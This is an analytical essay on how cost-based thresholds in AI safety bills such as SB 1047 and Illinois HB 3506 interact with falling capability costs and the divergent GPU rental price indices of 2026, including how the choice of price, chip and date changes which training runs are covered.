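### When an exempt model trails the leaders

Zvi Mowshowitz answered his own worry about SB 1047 by arguing that anyone training a $100 million model would be following developers of bigger ones. CNAS likewise expects wealthy developers to hold a relative advantage as long as they keep training larger models. If so, a regulated company would reach any dangerous ability, test for it and report on it before a $100 million run reached it, giving governments and the public a warning.

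How long a warning? Let K be the cost of the regulated run, T the legal threshold and d the factor by which the cost of a given ability falls each year. The ability becomes affordable below the line after

log(K / T) / log d years.

| Cost of the regulated run | Lag if costs fall 3.9-fold a year | Lag if costs fall 5.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $490 million | 14 months | 11 months |
| $1.5 billion | 24 months | 18 months |
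| $10 billion | 40 months | 31 months |

The lag grows as the leaders spend more. If their spending rises 3.4-fold a year and the cost of an ability falls 3.9-fold, each year's new models take about 11 months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. If spending rises 2.4-fold a year instead, the lag grows by about eight months a year. The lag would stay constant if spending on the largest runs stopped growing.

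A warning of a year or two helps only if someone acts on it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 proposal for rules on the most capable models, argues that the chance of a dangerous model falling below a fixed threshold rises over time, all else equal. It discusses thresholds measured in computing operations, but the argument applies more strongly to a dollar threshold. Heim and Koessler add that keeping a threshold below the frontier could make sense if society doesn't adapt quickly enough to models' growing abilities.

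The reply also depends on the biggest spender having the best model. In February 2025 One Useful Thing treated Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet together as the leading new models, though training Grok 3 had taken about 14 times as many operations. Later that year xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model had used. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some people suspected that xAI lacked improvements its competitors had found. If an efficient developer can build the leading model for less than $100 million, regulators will have had no advance warning from a regulated model.

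Open release also complicates a cost threshold. A developer can spend $90 million on a model and publish its parameters, and a second developer can then spend $60 million training it further. Neither would reach $100 million under a test that counts only the cost of each developer's final run. *Frontier AI Regulation* raises the same problem for limits on computing operations, where the combined total can pass the limit even though the first model didn't.

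*Frontier AI Regulation* describes two remedies. The first is a limit on training operations that falls by formula as newer models do better on standard benchmarks. A $100 million line would have to fall 3.9-fold a year to hold ability constant in the same way, reaching about $26 million after one year and $1.7 million after three. It would then cover the startups that legislators meant to spare by choosing a dollar figure. The second remedy is to cover any model more capable than the best ones already shown to be safe. This would track ability directly, but it would require guessing a model's ability before training, as SB 1047's original capability test did.

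## 2026: GPU rental prices rise and the limit tightens

Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. The figures come from Silicon Data, which sells GPU price indices, and appear in a Russian news report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). At those prices, the computing that $100 million buys on H100s fell by a third, from 7.1 × 10^25 operations to 4.7 × 10^25, reversing the trend of the previous three years. These conversions assume 16-bit training at 40% utilization, as do the later ones unless they mention 8-bit.

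### Three measures of one chip

Three measures of H100 rental prices each moved differently in the first quarter. SemiAnalysis publishes two of them, and the third comes from Ornn, a startup that compiles GPU prices.

| Measure of H100 rent | January 2026 | March 2026 | Change in what $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, middle of the range | $1.78 | $2.35 | Down 24% |
| SemiAnalysis' composite index | $2.82 | $2.80 | Up 1% |
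| Ornn's index | – | About 23% below January at its lowest in the quarter | Up 30% |

The Ornn figure comes from another Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which gives the same 23% fall for the B200. Contract prices had started rising earlier, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025.

Part of the disagreement comes from how cloud companies set prices. On-demand customers pay by the hour without a commitment. SemiAnalysis explains that a company usually keeps its posted on-demand price the same for a long time while the share of its chips being rented rises and falls, and that it often changes the price only after contract prices have moved. An index based largely on posted prices can therefore stay flat during a shortage. This probably explains the composite, but it doesn't explain Ornn's fall. According to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*,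 neither Ornn nor Silicon Data can see the biggest companies' contracts, so both rely on spot prices from smaller clouds, which fluctuate more.

In May, Semafor reported that the H100 price in Ornn's index had risen 63% in a month. Silicon Data's index rose only modestly over that period, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unsigned guide that favors Silicon Data's method.

Reports of Ornn's figures for the year to early autumn also disagree with each other, although they all cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Asianet Newsable says rents since January rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Russian report gives 54%, 111% and 143%. The lower H100 figure looks more reliable, because the Russian report probably confused rent increases with a separate comparison. Asianet Newsable describes that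 comparison, in which rents were 9% to 143% higher than if each chip had lost value evenly over six years. The lowest and highest "increases" in the Russian report are also 9% and 143%. Its H100 figure fits this explanation too. A chip losing value at that rate would lose an eighth of it in nine months, so a rent 35% above January's would be 54% above the level expected from that loss (1.35 / 0.875 = 1.54). The same calculation doesn't work for the H200, however, so Ornn's own figures would be needed to confirm the mix-up.

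### Prices from August to November

| Date in 2026 | Source of the price | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Silicon Data | Nearly $3 | – | $5.50–5.80 | – |
| September | Nebius, on-demand list price | $3.85 | $4.50 | $7.15 | $7.85 |
| From October 1 | Nebius, on-demand list price | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| October 16 | Index of completed rentals | $2.74 | – | – | – |
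| October 12–18 | Median advertised rate, provisional | $3.53 | – | – | – |
| End of October | Liquid Compute | – | – | – | $7.72 |
| Late November | Liquid Compute | – | – | – | $7.19 |
| November 28 | "Implied" price, index not named | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

Asianet Newsable (2026) took the new prices for Nebius, a cloud company that specializes in AI, from a notice to customers. The two H100 prices from mid-October come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the last row comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two November prices for the B300 are days apart, and one is 51% higher than the other.

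Long-standing customers faced higher prices when their contracts ran out. In November the cloud company IREN told investors that it had contracted H100s to a leading AI lab at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. An executive at Neysa, an Indian cloud company, said that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50% to 70% (Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*). Both companies sell computing and benefit from describing a strong market, but the indices moved in the same direction.

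By late November some prices for the newest chips were falling. Liquid Compute's B300 price fell 7% in under a month. Waters (2026) also says in *The Pump Before the Dump* that SemiAnalysis reported SpaceX cutting its Blackwell rents by as much as 35%. But H100, H200 and B200 prices were still rising that week on the index EconoTimes used.

### Why rents rose

In the spring, SemiAnalysis attributed the price rise to a surge in demand for running AI models, especially from agents, which are programs that use a model to work through long tasks. It reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a quarter, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Supply was also tight. Some memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, server makers raised their prices by more than their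 costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. AI labs also kept renewing their contracts for old H100s, so those chips never returned to the market.

This is the best-supported account, because it draws on SemiAnalysis' monthly survey of the market and names specific shortages. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals itself, so it sees the market closely but has a stake in it. Andreessen Horowitz provides weaker evidence of rising demand. It notes that token use had climbed since the spring on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, but cautions that this is only a partial view of demand. Even if token use and rental prices rose together, that doesn't show how much of the price increase was due to demand.

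Other commentators cited the Jevons paradox, the idea that total use of a resource rises when people can use it more efficiently. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, partly agrees. Token prices fell during 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and usage surged. But customers' spending on AI slowed sharply, and an economist at Ramp, a company that supplied some of the data, said the heaviest users were slowing down fastest. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had argued that rents could rise much further because AI tools returned five to ten times their cost. If customers were holding back by November, high rents were probably due more to scarce chips and the AI companies' own purchases than to what customers were willing to pay.

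Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, attributes November's fall in the B300's rental price to new American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Asian data centers that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity in the United States, he told Bloomberg in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. That would push prices down, but by his own account the price had already started falling in October, weeks before the government announced the limits.

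### Whether newer chips offset the rise

A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations an hour as an H100 at the same utilization, so it costs less per operation when its rent is less than about 2.3 times the H100's.

| Prices used | B200 rent divided by H100 rent | What $100 million buys on H100s | What $100 million buys on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, January (about $2 and $5) | 2.5 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
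| Silicon Data, August (about $3 and $5.65) | 1.9 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 |
| Nebius list, October | 1.9 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| EconoTimes, November 28 | 3.2 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

Newer chips offset some of the rise in rental prices in August but none of it in late November. A developer that spent $100 million renting the better-value chip each time got 7.1 × 10^25 operations in January and 5.7 × 10^25 in August, a drop of 20% instead of a third. If the hardware trend of 45% a year had continued, the same amount would have bought about 1.0 × 10^26 operations by the following January.

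The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory, which is very useful for running large models. In late November it rented for 2.3 times as much. The market price of a GPU-hour therefore partly reflects the value of things other than arithmetic, yet a cost test uses that price to measure arithmetic.

These prices also change how accurate Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 prediction looks that 10^26 operations would soon cost less than $100 million. On B200s, that many operations cost $71 million at the early March rental price Tunguz quoted, but about $154 million in January and $174 million in August at Silicon Data's prices. Whether the cost in 16-bit arithmetic ever fell below $100 million depends on which index is right, and if it did, it didn't stay there.

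How much the legal limit tightened depends on whether a law sets a minimum number of operations as well as a dollar threshold. SB 1047 and New York's original act required a run to meet both, so the smallest covered run on B200s would have fallen from 1.4 × 10^26 operations in March to the minimum of 10^26 in August. The run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations that fell outside New York's act in March, at $86 million, would have cost $209 million in August. Illinois HB 3506 has only a dollar threshold, so its limit on B200s would have kept falling, to 5.7 × 10^25 operations in August and 3.4 × 10^25 at the late November price, a quarter of its March level.

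### $2.74 or $3.53

In mid-October the index of completed H100 rentals, which gives more weight to larger rentals and damps unusually big movements, stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised rate, based on 36 listings by 34 companies, was $3.53. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly because they use different data and cover different periods, but a developer applying a cost test that week would still have had to choose one.

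For 16-bit training the choice makes no difference at the 10^26 line, since the run costs $192 million at one price and $248 million at the other. In 8-bit arithmetic the two prices can fall on opposite sides of $100 million:

| Utilization, 8-bit arithmetic | 10^26 operations at $2.74 | 10^26 operations at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $128 million | $165 million |
| 35% | $110 million | $142 million |
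| 40% | $96 million | $124 million |
| 45% | $85 million | $110 million |
| 50% | $77 million | $99 million |

The two prices put this run on opposite sides of $100 million when utilization is between 38.5% and 49.5%. Below that range, the run costs more than $100 million at either price, and above it, less. A developer has to forecast utilization before training starts, and a few weeks of machine failures could lower it from 42% to 37%. At $2.74, that drop alone raises the cost from $92 million to $104 million.

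The choice of price affects fewer runs under SB 1047 than the table suggests. At 40% utilization, $100 million buys 1.04 × 10^26 operations at the lower price and 8.1 × 10^25 at the higher one. Because of the bill's operations limit, the price would have determined coverage only for runs between 1.00 and 1.04 × 10^26 operations. At 50% utilization, the range is 1.01 to 1.30 × 10^26. Under HB 3506, the price matters for every run between the operation counts for the two prices.

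### Reading "market price" against the market

Suppose a developer plans a run of 36 million H100-hours, which in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization is just over 10^26 operations. Each of these is, in some sense, a market price for it in 2026:

| Price | Per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest listing, July | $1.38 | $50 million |
| One-year contract, middle of the range, April | $2.40 | $86 million |
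| Completed rentals, October | $2.74 | $99 million |
| Median advertised rate, October | $3.53 | $127 million |
| Nebius list price, October | $4.50 | $162 million |
| Google Cloud list price, July | $11.06 | $398 million |

The July prices come from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

SB 1047 referred to average market prices. If that means the average price people paid, the index of completed rentals fits best, though an index of smaller clouds leaves out a large part of the market. If it means an average across sellers, the result depends on how many expensive sellers the sample includes and how much weight each gets. SemiAnalysis and CF Benchmarks both average market prices, but SemiAnalysis gives large clouds more weight in its composite, while CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method that the company's oversight body had not approved,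 leaves out the largest clouds.

New York's original act added the word "published". The obvious reading is the price a cloud company posts, which favors $3.53 over $2.74. But the index of completed rentals is also published, so a developer could argue that it counts too. Posted prices are a weaker measure during a shortage, when there may be no GPUs to rent at those prices. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

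The word "prevailing" in HB 3506 suggests the price most customers pay at the time. That reading excludes the top and bottom rows of the table, but any of the middle rows could still fit. Customers negotiate most rentals privately, so outsiders may not be able to look up the prevailing price.

Contract length matters most for the companies these laws target, because AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which can be much cheaper. In November IREN reported signing a five-year deal at $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment and a shorter one at over $40 million. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that contracts of five years or more were priced at between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. These prices are per megawatt, and the chips may differ between deals, so the discount for any one type of chip is uncertain. Silicon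 Data (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than on-demand rentals and sometimes cost more, but its price curve stops at three years, and short-term prices rose a good deal after April.

If the discount is about half, a lab could pay $60 million for a run that would count as $120 million under a test based on short-term prices. The gap is larger for a company that signed before the rise. udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) notes that customers on fixed-price contracts from the previous two years were paying less than the spot price. A test based on market prices is not supposed to depend on what a developer paid, but it was easier to defend when developers paid close to the market price.

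The date on which computing is priced matters more when rents change quickly. By Ornn's index, a training run valued at $70 million at the start of the month when rents rose 63% would have been valued at $114 million at the end. SB 1047 and New York's act fix the price when training starts, so a developer could change its legal position by starting a few weeks earlier, perhaps before the design was ready. Michigan's HB 4668 removes the incentive to start early by pricing computing as the developer uses it.

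None of these phrases specifies the chip. The natural reading is that they mean the chip the developer uses. At late November prices, the choice of chip makes a large difference to a test with only a dollar figure. A run of 4 × 10^25 operations would cost $83 million on H100s, $118 million on B200s, $134 million on B300s and $193 million on H200s. HB 3506 would cover the run on every chip except the H100. Averaging prices over all chips would avoid this difference, but somebody would have to decide how to combine prices for chips that do different amounts of work in an hour.

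### What "reasonably assessed" leaves open

The word "reasonably" in SB 1047 presumably rules out valuing a training run at the cheapest marketplace listing and calling that the average. It probably doesn't require the developer to find a single correct price, because none exists. CF Benchmarks says it designed an index because no transparent reference price is "widely established".

A developer planning to use 36 million H100-hours in October could therefore have cited the prices of completed rentals, calculated a cost of $99 million and stayed outside the law's scope. That choice would have been defensible because customers actually paid those prices, but a regulator could also have defended using the median advertised rate. In such a case, the wording favors the developer, who makes the first assessment.

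None of the bills requires a developer to record its method before training and use the same one for every model. Such a requirement would narrow the developer's discretion by preventing it from picking $2.74 for one run and $3.53 for the next.

### Naming an index

A legislature could also specify which price developers use to calculate the cost of computing. At the start of December 2026, S&P Global Energy launched daily assessments of US rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 under its Platts brand, which oil and power traders have long used for reference prices. A law could base the cost of computing on the average Platts price for the relevant chip over the 30 days before training starts. Two developers with the same chips, hours and starting date would calculate the same cost, and a regulator could check it in minutes.

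Using a published price index would still mean choosing among the rows of the table. Platts covers on-demand rentals and interruptible ones, which are cheaper because the cloud company can take the chips back, but not the long contracts that big labs sign. It covers only four Nvidia chips, so a law would need another rule for Google's TPUs. A private company would also control the number used to determine who is subject to the law, and could change its method. CF Benchmarks' draft has some safeguards a statute could copy, such as limiting any one cloud company to 25% of the weight and temporarily excluding one whose average price jumps by more than a third between calculations. However, the draft deliberately avoids averaging prices over time, which suits traders but would let a developer begin training in an hour when prices are low.

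Futures contracts, which fix a price today for a later date, would help developers plan. The exchange operators CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange have announced plans for contracts on GPU rental prices. With an active market, a developer could see in March what traders expected H100 rental prices to be in September and judge whether a training run was likely to cross the legal threshold. Semafor doubts that such a market will work without the largest cloud companies, which benefit from keeping their prices opaque. The contracts would also have to settle against an index, so their value would depend on how that index defines the market price. A developer could use futures to protect its budget against rising rents but not to fix its legal status, which would still depend on the price on the day training began.
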